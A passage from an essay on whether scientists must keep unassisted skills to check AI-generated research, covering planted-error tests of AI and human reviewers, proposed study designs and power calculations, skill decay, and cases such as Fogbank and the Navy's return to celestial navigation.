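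AI systems might learn to make this judgement too, but an early attempt went badly. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and it relied mainly on AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who checked the translations themselves. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but one user could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error. These were quick reactions on a forum, and newer models may do better.

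Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system could ever do this reliably. They show that no program can decide, for every possible definition, whether the defined object exists, so no program can always tell whether a faithful translation is possible. The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on whether people need to keep the skill, because people can't decide every case either, and a checker only has to be right about the definitions mathematicians actually use.

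### AI reviewers and planted errors

Most of science has no proof assistant, so it matters more whether AI reviewers can find errors in ordinary papers. In Litvak's test, eleven AI systems reviewed ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and about whether it reported everything the researchers had measured. Their absence should make a reader wonder whether the researchers had reported only favorable results. No system raised this, and, as with the greenhouse confounder, nothing on the page was wrong. Litvak thinks that a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements, but the study did not test any human reviewers.

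The misses also overlapped far more than they would have by chance. Seven errors escaped all eleven systems. If the systems had missed errors independently at their individual rates, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been under 2%. Section 2 described this kind of shared blind spot. Running a single model three times found no new errors.

The test has other weaknesses. Litvak did not count false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, so an author would have to read about seven comments for each planted error the system found. An AI system judged whether the comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

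In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. Skepthical runs code to check numbers, uses computer algebra to check mathematics, and looks up cited papers. The table compares it with GPT-5.5, which had long instructions but none of these tools.

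| Share of planted errors found | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Machine learning, Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |

The planted errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. Both systems in the table did worst on astrophysics citations, where catching an error often requires reading the cited paper. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have downloaded those papers but never did, whereas Skepthical's design forces it to.

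When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code in one sentence to write a referee report, it caught 29% of the astrophysics errors. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check, it caught 61%. This supports the upward shift, because anyone can now run those instructions, including people who could not have done the checks themselves. But people who knew what goes wrong in papers had to design the checks, so some of the skill has moved from the reviewer's many users to the few people who set it up.

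On papers without planted errors, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among those from the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A scientist who can't do the mathematics would have trouble telling which to ignore. These figures are uncertain because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge the mathematical complaints. AI systems also decided which planted errors each reviewer had found, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

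For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 60 published AI papers in which it had flagged at least one serious problem. Human experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 problems it reported. In a separate test on five of the team's own papers, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

### How human reviewers compare

The 60 papers had passed human peer review. The experts who confirmed the 263 mistakes considered 86 of them potentially serious, so reviewers had either missed these 86 or let them through. Bianchi and colleagues had selected papers with a suspected serious mistake, so these figures don't show how common serious mistakes are in published papers generally.

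Medical journals have tested human reviewers with planted errors too. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. On average, reviewers found 2.6 errors in the first, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, an earlier experiment at the same journal, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in one paper, and reviewers commented on an average of two.

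The 30% and 71% figures come from tests too different to show that AI reviewers are already more than twice as good as people. The medical reviewers assessed clinical papers decades ago, and the errors in those papers were different from Litvak's. The reviewers were also writing a recommendation for an editor, and someone who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. An AI reviewer that makes fifty comments on a paper has many more chances to hit a planted error than a person who makes ten.

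Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three people each catch a third of the errors independently, together they catch 70%, close to the best AI system's score. Real reviewers probably do worse because they tend to notice the same obvious faults. On the other hand, Litvak deliberately made the test harder for AI by replacing the first set of errors after the models caught nearly all of them.

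Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers to short training, either in person or through a self-taught package. The training made only a slight difference to the number of major errors they found. This is one of the few experiments to vary a checker's training at random, and it gives little reason to hope that a refresher course would restore a lost ability to check. But the training taught people how to review papers, not how to do research, and years of doing research could still have a much larger effect.

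*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest comparison of human and AI reviewers on the same material, 72 student projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. About five fellow students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and added to their comments. Four versions of an AI reviewer assessed the same projects. On average, each version raised about a third of the points that the students and instructor had raised, and the simplest version made six or seven major criticisms per project that none of them had made.

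The AI reviewers found code that ran without any warning but computed the wrong thing. In one example, an analysis used simulated data when it should have used real data. People more often noticed a misread statistical result, a conclusion that didn't follow, or a way to fix a failing model. All four AI versions missed 271 of the points people raised, and more than half of these concerned interpretation or argument.

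This is encouraging for supporters of the upward shift, because the machines did best at tedious code checks and the people at judging what the results meant. It also suggests that the two kinds of reviewer make different mistakes. However, the people were statistics students who had fitted such models themselves, and the study can't show whether they would have understood the results as well without that practice. The team also didn't verify every AI criticism, so some of the errors the machines seemed to find may have been false alarms.

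### Who checks the checker?

A common objection to all machine checking is that someone has to check the checker. If a second AI system does it, a third has to check the second, and so on. This chain, like Hardwig's chain of trust, seems to need a person at the end who can do the work.

The best reply is that people can score a checker on known errors without being able to find those errors themselves. A laboratory manager who knows no statistics could run an AI reviewer on papers with planted errors and compare its comments with the answer key. Planting an error is also much easier than finding one. Anybody can swap two digits in a table or delete a sentence, and Zubeldia and colleagues used AI systems to plant their errors.

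The reply works for measuring the share of errors that a checker catches, but much less well for measuring false alarms. When a checker complains about a real paper, someone has to judge whether the complaint is justified, because nobody has a complete list of the paper's original errors. Bianchi and colleagues needed experts to judge their 316 complaints. An unskilled manager could avoid this problem by testing the checker on artificial papers known to be correct, but the checker might behave differently on real ones.

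Even the share of errors caught depends on which errors the test contains. Suppose a checker catches 80% of inserted mistakes and 20% of omissions. It will score 74% on a test where one error in ten is an omission, but catch only 50% of errors in a field where half are omissions. Nobody knows the true mix of errors in psychology or astrophysics papers, and finding out would take people who can recognise errors that no one planted.

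Somebody also has to choose which errors to plant in a test. Litvak started from 62 types, drawing on checklists that researchers had compiled from their experience of how studies go wrong. Before chemists criticised the A-Lab, a test of automated laboratories might well have left out the mistake of ignoring disordered versions of a compound. As AI systems make new kinds of mistake, somebody must notice them and add them to the tests. This probably requires people with first-hand knowledge of the research, though a few of them could write tests for thousands of scientists who lack it.

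## How to test which skills checking depends on

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by measurement. Suppose the plant scientist's institute plants known errors of one type in analyses that its AI system produced. It sends the analyses to some scientists who can fit a model by hand and to others who can't, and leaves every other check in place, including colleagues, software and an AI reviewer. Let $D_1$ be the share of planted errors that anyone or anything catches when the scientist has the skill, and $D_0$ the share when she lacks it. The detection gap for that skill and that type of error is

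$$D_1 - D_0$$

The skill is load-bearing wherever this gap stays above zero.

Leaving the other checks in place can change the result a great deal. Suppose that, working alone, the skilled scientists catch 60% of the errors and the others catch 45%, a gap of 15 points. Both groups then get an AI reviewer that catches 70%. If its misses are independent of theirs, the total caught is 88% with the skilled scientists and 83.5% with the others, so the gap shrinks to 4.5 points. If the misses overlap differently, the gap could be anything from zero to 15 points. Nearly all the experiments in Section 4 measured people checking alone, so they can't show how large the gap would be with other checks in place.

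A group may also catch more errors only because it complains more. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend mixing sound analyses with the faulty ones and calculating a standard measure of sensitivity,

$$d' = z(\text{share of errors caught}) - z(\text{share of sound work rejected})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose the scientists who catch 60% of errors also reject 20% of sound analyses, while those who catch 45% reject only 10%. The first group's $d'$ is about 1.10 and the second's about 1.16. The first group is no better at telling good work from bad, and the second could probably match its catch rate by being less patient.

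### Thirty combinations of skill and error

An AI system could make different kinds of error in the fertiliser experiment, and a skill that helps with one may be useless for another. The system could add up a column incorrectly (an arithmetic slip) or divide by the number of plants instead of its square root (a wrong formula). It could also treat leaves as independent (an unsuitable method), ignore where the plants stood (an omission), or test greenness when the scientist wanted to know about yield (a wrong question).

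In the table, "tested" means researchers have compared how often people with more or less of a skill, or of something close to it, notice that type of error. "Suggested" means the evidence is an argument, a case report or an indirect result.

| Skill | Arithmetic slip | Wrong formula | Unsuitable method | Omission | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating magnitudes | Tested | Suggested | Suggested | Unknown | Unknown |
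| Deriving by hand | Suggested | Suggested | Unknown | Suggested | Unknown |
| Reading raw data | Unknown | Unknown | Suggested | Suggested | Unknown |
| Running the experiment | Unknown | Unknown | Suggested | Suggested | Unknown |
| Choosing the method | Unknown | Unknown | Tested | Suggested | Unknown |
| Stating the question | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Suggested |

Only two of the thirty cells are marked "tested", and both were tested only loosely. For arithmetic slips, the evidence comes from LaCour and colleagues' experiment with a rigged calculator, which used a numeracy test that covered estimation along with much else.

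The closest test for unsuitable methods is *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals at a large technology company. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, with help from an AI agent. The data did not record who had left, so each participant had to invent a stand-in for leaving. The agent tended to construct the stand-in from certain columns, such as working hours, and then predict it from the same columns. The resulting model looks about 90% accurate but gives no information about who will leave.

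Fifteen participants got as far as building a model. Eleven of the models had this fault, and none of the eleven people who built them noticed it. The only two participants who recognised the problem were experienced data scientists, but this is weak evidence that scientists need to keep their unassisted skills. Six of the fifteen counted as experts, so even if expertise made no difference, there would be a one in seven chance that both people who noticed were experts. The participants also rated their own expertise.

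The same professionals then checked a plan and a finished analysis without AI, and whether they caught an error depended heavily on the error. The analysis was meant to study how people adopt a piece of software, and 14 of the 20 objected that it had dropped everyone who never used it. Nobody noticed that the text interpreted a negative correlation when the correlations were practically zero. Readers can see the first error in the description of the method, but to find the second they have to compare a sentence with a number.

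Most of the "suggested" cells rest on cases from earlier sections. A hand estimate would probably have exposed the error in the Sleipner analysis, the A-Lab's critics read its diffraction patterns, and Lean users found formal statements that did not match the textbook. The entries for running the experiment rest largely on Bisht and colleagues' argument that hands-on work teaches people what to doubt. The evidence for choosing the method also includes a correlation. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology, but a higher rating doesn't mean that the reviewer noticed what was missing.

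Only some of the seventeen unknown cells deserve a study. Being able to run experiments probably doesn't help anyone find a mistake in addition, and software can catch that mistake anyway. The blank column for wrong questions matters more, because supporters of the upward shift expect people to specialise in judging whether a question is the right one. Omissions also deserve priority because they were the errors that all eleven AI reviewers missed in Litvak's test.

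### Planting a fair error

A badly planted error can test the wrong skill. If someone flips a sign in one line of a derivation and leaves the next line alone, a reader who doesn't understand the physics can still see that the two lines don't match, and algebra software can detect the mismatch too. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) discusses this problem for tests of AI systems and recommends errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside the conditions in which it holds.

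Electron microscopes provide an example. The wavelength of an electron accelerated through a modest voltage $V$ is

$$\lambda = \frac{h}{\sqrt{2meV}}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant and $m$ and $e$ are the electron's mass and charge. At 300,000 volts, a common setting for imaging proteins, this gives 2.24 picometres. But electrons at that voltage travel at more than three quarters of the speed of light, so the formula needs a correction for relativity, and the true figure is 1.97 picometres. To plant the error well, a researcher would use 2.24 in every later step and change each result that depends on it. A checker could then redo all the sums without finding a fault. She would have to know when the formula applies.

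If checkers can see the code and records, the planted error has to be consistent there too. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes planting errors in AI-generated research projects by letting test data leak into the training data, then altering the logs to match. AI auditors looked for the error using either the project's paper alone or the paper, logs and code. Studies of people should vary access in the same way, because skill at reading raw data can't help someone who has only the paper.

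The researcher also has to make sure that each planted error is really an error and not an acceptable alternative. Published papers also contain mistakes of their own, and if a checker finds one, an automatic score would count it as a false alarm, as Abram points out.

The test also needs several different errors of each type. Schroter and colleagues found that the *BMJ* reviewers from Section 7 caught only about 30% of the major errors on average, but more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted the biased randomisation. A test with biased randomisation as its only unsuitable method would have made the reviewers look twice as good at finding errors.

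### Why a warning inflates the result

People who know that a paper contains an error can keep searching until they find it. In ordinary work, a scientist also has to decide whether there is an error to find, and she usually stops when nothing looks odd. Abram calls checking without a warning far more realistic and far harder. A warning also makes people more willing to report problems, so they can catch more errors without having better judgement.

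Even unintended hints can have this effect. Some *BMJ* reviewers looked up the papers, realised that someone had deliberately corrupted them, and searched harder. LaCour and colleagues avoided the problem by deceiving their students about the study's purpose. Such deception would be hard to justify with working scientists, whose colleagues may rely on the results. A laboratory could instead ask its scientists to agree to a year in which some analyses contain planted errors, without saying which, and keep a list of them so that none is published.

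Planting too many errors also warns scientists to check the AI's work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. Scientists who find that half of their AI system's analyses are wrong will soon check everything, so their behavior is poor evidence of how they treat a system that is wrong once a month.

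Realistic tests take a lot of time, however. If one analysis in ten contains a planted error, a scientist has to check 100 analyses to be tested on ten errors. At half an hour each, that takes 50 hours. Few scientists would volunteer for 50 hours in a laboratory study, so the checking would have to be part of their normal job, spread over months.

### Randomly assigned practice

The most informative design is to take scientists who use AI every day and randomly choose some to practise a skill without it. For six months, half might do one analysis a week by hand. The other half would spend the same time on something useful, such as learning how AI analyses tend to fail. Otherwise, any benefit of practising by hand might come from the extra attention to checking. This comparison also matches the dispute, since supporters of the upward shift don't propose that scientists do nothing with the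 time they save. Afterwards, both groups would check analyses with planted errors.

The *BMJ* trial mentioned in Section 7, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), comes closest to this design. It randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Two to three months later, the untrained reviewers found on average 2.13 of nine major errors in a new paper, compared with 2.96 for the workshop group and 3.14 for the self-taught group, a gain of about ten percentage points. About six months after that paper, the averages were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37, in the same order. The differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment, partly because the untrained reviewers had improved, perhaps from practice on the earlier papers.

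The trial also shows what can go wrong with such a test. Only 48% of the eligible reviewers agreed to take part, and those who dropped out had found fewer errors at the start than those who stayed (2.11 versus 2.67). Every test paper was bad, so the trial could not measure false alarms. This matters because the trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection, so some of their gain may have come from being harsher.

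Later reviews of the evidence also suggest that short courses help little. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools four trials, including the *BMJ* trial, finds that training has no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned scientists to months of doing research by hand and then tested whether they catch more errors.

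To study people like the plant scientist's student, researchers would have to randomly assign beginners to learn a method by hand or with AI from the start. A university might reasonably refuse to do this for a whole doctorate, but it could for one statistics course and test the students a year later.

### Before and after a tool arrived

A much cheaper method is to compare scientists who trained before a tool existed with those who trained after, but the earlier group is also older. If people who finished their doctorates in 2018 catch more errors than people who finished in 2026, the reason may be eight more years of experience with errors. The younger group may have advantages of its own, such as more practice with AI's typical mistakes. Comparing the groups at the same age would help, but that requires test results for the earlier group from 2018.

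Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, propose that an organisation introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, so that at any given time some teams have had it for a year, some for a month and some not at all. Researchers would regularly test how many errors each team catches without the tool. Because all the teams are observed over the same period, changes in staffing or in the type of work should affect teams with and without the tool alike. The researchers would separately choose teams at random to receive training that replaces the lost practice. Suitable teams are hard to find because people in most sciences already use AI, and a group that has never used it is unlikely to be typical. The design is still feasible for a new kind of tool, such as an agent that runs a whole laboratory workflow.

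### Following the same people, and tracing real errors

Following individual scientists for years avoids differences between generations, because each person is compared with her earlier self. The main weakness, as the colonoscopy study in Section 5 shows, is that when performance falls after a tool arrives, the patients, the workload or the doctors' effort may have changed too. Researchers can reduce this problem by planning the measurements in advance. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a prospective colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues that studied both learning and deskilling in doctors with different levels of experience.

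People may get better at being tested when they are tested repeatedly, as the untrained *BMJ* reviewers apparently did. The tests may also change in difficulty, which would look like a change in the people. By Gan and Gan's calculation, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures $d'$ with a standard error of about 0.25, so it could not reliably detect a fall from 1.65 to 1.5 in one scientist. Averaging over many people would reveal a decline of that size. Each round should test people both with and without AI, since the two abilities can change separately.

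Tracing how people found real errors doesn't require planting any, and it can reveal errors that nobody would have thought to plant. But a case report seldom shows what an unskilled person would have done. *Position* describes a complexity theorist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem, noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work, and corrected a false assumption in a lemma. The paper concludes that without such expertise the same process would probably have failed or produced something misleading. That is likely, but nobody tested it by giving the draft to a non-expert.

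Journals could make these accounts far more useful by asking, whenever they publish a correction, who noticed the error, what made them look, and how they confirmed it. It would help even more to know who had read the paper earlier and missed the error. The answers still wouldn't give a detection rate, but they would be a good source of errors to plant in experiments.

### How many scientists a study needs

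A study that is too small will often miss a real gap. Suppose researchers want to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 45%. They accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. If every judgement came from a different person, the number they would need in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.55\right]}{(0.60 - 0.45)^2} \approx 170$$

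The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Recruiting 170 scientists per group would be difficult, so researchers would ask each one for several judgements. Judgements from the same person resemble each other, so the study needs more of them in total. With ten judgements per scientist and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it needs $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as many, or about 323 per group. That requires 33 scientists per group. A researcher who forgot this correction would recruit 17 and have much less than an 80% chance of finding the gap.

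Asking each person for more judgements has limited value. With forty judgements each, the study would still need 21 scientists per group, and it would need at least 17 however many judgements each person made. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. If it were 0.3, the study would need 63 scientists per group with ten judgements each.

These figures are for people working alone. If the scientists also had the AI reviewer from the earlier example, the researchers would need about 180 scientists per group to detect the difference between 88% and 83.5%. They could use fewer by running the AI reviewer first, planting only the errors it missed, and giving the scientists its report as they would see it in practice. If the groups caught 60% and 45% of these errors, 33 scientists per group would again be enough. Multiplying this 15-point difference by the 30% of errors that the AI reviewer misses gives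 the 4.5-point difference between 88% and 83.5%.

Showing that a skill doesn't matter is much harder than showing that it does. If a study with 33 scientists per group found no difference at all, the true gap could still be about ten percentage points in either direction. If the groups are in fact equally good, each catching about half of the errors, a study would need about 235 scientists per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point advantage for the skilled group. Supporters of the upward shift therefore need larger studies than their opponents, and a small study that finds "no significant difference" should not count as confirming their view.

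### Results that would favour each side

One test would compare scientists who practise working by hand with scientists who spend the same hours learning how AI fails. Both groups would check AI work with help from AI reviewers and colleagues. If the first group caught more errors without raising more false alarms, the case for keeping unassisted skills would be much stronger. The result would be especially persuasive if the additional errors were unsuitable methods and omissions, which can do great damage and are hard to detect. It would matter less if they were only arithmetic slips, because software can deal with those.

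The case for the upward shift would be supported by a large study that found little difference in error-catching between scientists who kept their unassisted skills and those who didn't. It would also be supported if scientists who studied AI's failures caught more errors than those who practised by hand, because practice would then be the worse use of time even if it helped a little. The most convincing evidence would be that people who never learned to do the work unaided caught as many errors as people who had.

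Both sides are probably partly right. People who once learned to fit models may keep catching bad ones for decades without practice, while people who never learned may not catch them. In that case, doctoral students should learn the skill, but their supervisors could stop practising it. Gan and Gan's proposed study could detect whether the skill lasts, since they note that stable unaided performance despite less practice would mean it fades slowly. The experiment with beginners is needed to test whether people who never learned the skill can catch bad models.

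Neither a higher catch rate among skilled people nor a fall in unaided performance would show by itself which skills checking depends on, for the reasons in Sections 4 and 5.

### How soon better models could date the answer

A detection gap applies only to the set of checks used to measure it, and these checks are changing quickly. The six-month practice trial would probably take more than a year from recruitment to publication. Over four months in 2026, the best score on First Proof's new problems rose from six or seven out of ten to nine. By the time the trial was published, the system whose work its scientists had checked and the reviewer that had helped them would both be outdated.

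Better AI reviewers will usually reduce how much human skill adds to checking. In Gan and Gan's model, the more informative an automated checker is, the fewer additional errors an extra unit of human skill catches while the checker works, with exceptions mainly where detection is low and the limit on false alarms is strict. The contribution of human skill can also change without a new AI model. Lee and colleagues gave some of their AI reviewers files of instructions on statistical method. Those reviewers flagged faulty inference that reviewers without the files missed, though the reviewers without them were consistently good at finding errors in code. A laboratory that changed only the instructions could therefore change which human skill it depended on.

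Findings about how quickly a skill fades and whether practice restores it should last longer than findings that depend on a particular AI model, because human memory and habits mainly determine them and don't change with each AI release. Researchers can update the model-dependent findings if they save which planted errors each scientist caught. They can then run a new AI reviewer on the same material and recalculate within a day how many errors the skilled group catches that the AI misses.

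The recalculated figure will be only approximate, because scientists might have behaved differently if they had seen the new reviewer's report. It also becomes useless if the planted errors leak into the training data of later models, so the material has to stay private. A new system may also make kinds of mistakes that nobody planted. Researchers would have to add those as they appeared and test them on another 33 scientists per group.

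## What it costs to keep a skill and to lose one

Even if checking AI depends on a skill, the skill may not be worth keeping, because practising it takes time that scientists could spend on research. The US Navy faced a similar choice when it began to replace sextants and charts with a computer system that tracks a ship by GPS and radar. According to Michigan Public (2016), the head of its training, Rear Admiral Michael White, said that young officers had to learn the complex new system and that "we don't have infinite training time available". Similarly, a student who spends a week fitting models by hand can't spend that week learning something else, such as how AI analyses go wrong.

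A scientist learns a skill once but has to practise it for as long as she wants to keep it. Suppose the plant scientist took 200 hours to learn to fit models by hand and now practises for two hours in each of 46 working weeks a year. After a little over two years, she has spent longer practising than she did learning. Over a thirty-year career, practice takes nearly fourteen times as long as learning did.

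As AI improves, each hour of practice without it also displaces more work. If AI lets her finish in one hour an analysis that used to take four, two hours of unassisted practice take the place of two analyses, which would once have taken her eight hours. A better system probably also makes fewer errors for her to catch. This is a good argument for the upward shift, and it gets stronger as the tools improve. She can lose less work by practising on the institute's current results, since redoing an analysis by hand also checks the AI's version.

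### How fast an unused skill fades

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then tested them again. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations. It leaves out three results from within a day of training, which showed practically no loss.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss |
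|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

After more than a year, the average person did only about as well as someone in the bottom tenth had done straight after training. But the losses in the table don't grow steadily. They are larger after two weeks than after two months, probably because the studies with different gaps also tested different tasks.

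The type of skill seems to matter at least as much as how long it goes unused. Mental tasks faded more than physical ones (a loss of 1.15 against 0.75), and accuracy faded about three times as much as speed (1.00 against 0.32). Open-ended tasks such as problem solving faded more than fixed sequences such as a pilot's pre-flight checks, which Arthur and colleagues had not expected. Checking is mostly open-ended mental work that has to be accurate, so it depends on the kinds of skill that faded most. A checker may also get little warning that her accuracy has slipped, because she still works at about her usual pace.

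However, 88% of these results came from laboratory experiments, in which people typically learned a task to a set standard and then stopped. A scientist who has fitted models for ten years has practised far beyond that point. Earlier reviewers thought such extra practice was the best protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this, but only 30 of their results included any information about extra practice.

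A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People who did not use a skill lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind that analysis, estimates that the whole gain disappears within one to two and a half years. It also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

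These figures apply better to a chemist's skill at the bench than to a statistician's judgement. Tatel counts something as a procedural skill only if it produces a physical action, so reciting the steps of a recipe doesn't qualify, and neither would deciding whether to count leaves or plants. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covers skills people learn for their jobs. It found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long the skill had gone unused.

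Unused skills fade, and newly learned ones may be mostly gone within a year or two. But nobody has shown how quickly an experienced scientist loses the ability to notice that an analysis is wrong.

### Relearning, and knowing when to start

People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested himself on lists of meaningless syllables in the 1880s, saved about a fifth of the original time when he relearned a list after a month. A skill that makes sense to the learner probably comes back faster. Researchers who study skill decay have to guard against relearning, because people who try a task several times in a later test improve during the test and so seem to have forgotten less.

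Efforts to relearn complicated tasks have had mixed results. By one estimate, the US military spends $36,000 on basic training for each recruit, and it has worried for decades about how much retraining its reservists need when it calls them up. Tatel describes research on tank crews' tasks, such as operating a missile launcher, in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what people had forgotten.

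If a skill can be relearned quickly, constant practice takes more time than it saves. Suppose the plant scientist could relearn model fitting in 40 hours after five years without it. Practising for those five years would take 460 hours, so she would save 420 hours by letting the skill go, even if she were certain to need it again.

However, she has to know when to start relearning. If a company withdraws its AI tool, everyone notices, and scientists can spend a few weeks getting back into practice. But if the AI's analysis is wrong and she has forgotten that leaves on one plant resemble each other, nothing in its tidy report will show her that she needs a refresher course. Fast relearning therefore weakens the case for practising to be ready when a tool fails, but it has much less effect on the case for practising to catch errors.

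Scheduled refreshers are a possible compromise, since they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If people lose half their accuracy in 6.5 months at a steady rate, a refresher every three months would keep the loss below a quarter. Whether this rate of loss holds for statistical judgement is unknown, but an institute could find out by testing its scientists before each refresher.

### When nobody is left to teach it

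Relearning also requires a teacher or a good record. Polanyi wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that an art unused for a generation is lost, usually permanently. His example was the long effort, with microscopes and chemistry, to make violins as fine as those Stradivari made routinely.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they held, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that later wanted them would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy.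 The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Their evidence includes the recollections of designers, who may overrate how hard they would be to replace. Calling it "reinvention" also implies that people could regain the skill, and the practical question is how much time, work and money that would take.

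The best-documented cost of losing a skill comes from the case of Fogbank, a material in the American W76 warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, describes what happened. A government plant made Fogbank in the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration began a programme in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of the process. Almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, and spent $69 million on the problem.

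Of that sum, $22 million paid for fixing Fogbank production and $23 million for developing a substitute. The other $24 million, about a third of the total, meanwhile kept an assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

GAO mainly blamed bad management. The new Fogbank factory opened about a year late, almost exactly the length of the programme's delay. NNSA had also diverted money from the pilot plant and put off work on a substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, answering a journalist who had blamed lost expertise, argued that the audit showed mismanagement instead. An official reply on the center's site attributes the trouble to the normal difficulty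 of restarting complex production, made worse by retirements, and adds that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

Both explanations can be true, because good managers would have allowed more time for relearning a lost process. Either way, Polanyi's claim looks too strong for this case. The skill came back in a programme that NNSA then expected to cost about $3.1 billion, so the overrun was roughly 2% of the total. (That excludes what the delay cost the Navy. The break in production was probably also shorter than a generation.)

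Keeping the skill might not have been cheaper than losing it. If a Fogbank plant on standby had cost as much each year as the assembly plant did, three years of standby would have cost more than the whole overrun. Detailed records made while the experts were still there would surely have cost far less than either.

Losing a skill also matters less if people can get the same result another way, as they did with the substitute material. Polanyi's violins may be another example. Fritz and colleagues, in *Player preferences among new and old violins* (2012), asked 21 violinists to compare three new instruments with three old Italian ones without seeing which was which. The players' favourite was new, and their least favourite was a Stradivari.

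### Three hours with the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation and later brought it back. In celestial navigation, a sailor works out a ship's position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant. The Naval Academy ended its course in 1998 (Laursen, 2015, *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*), and the Navy stopped training the fleet in 2006. Fear of cyberattacks on navigation systems led the Navy to resume training for officers in 2011 and the Academy to bring back brief lessons in 2015. An instructor at the Academy told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup".

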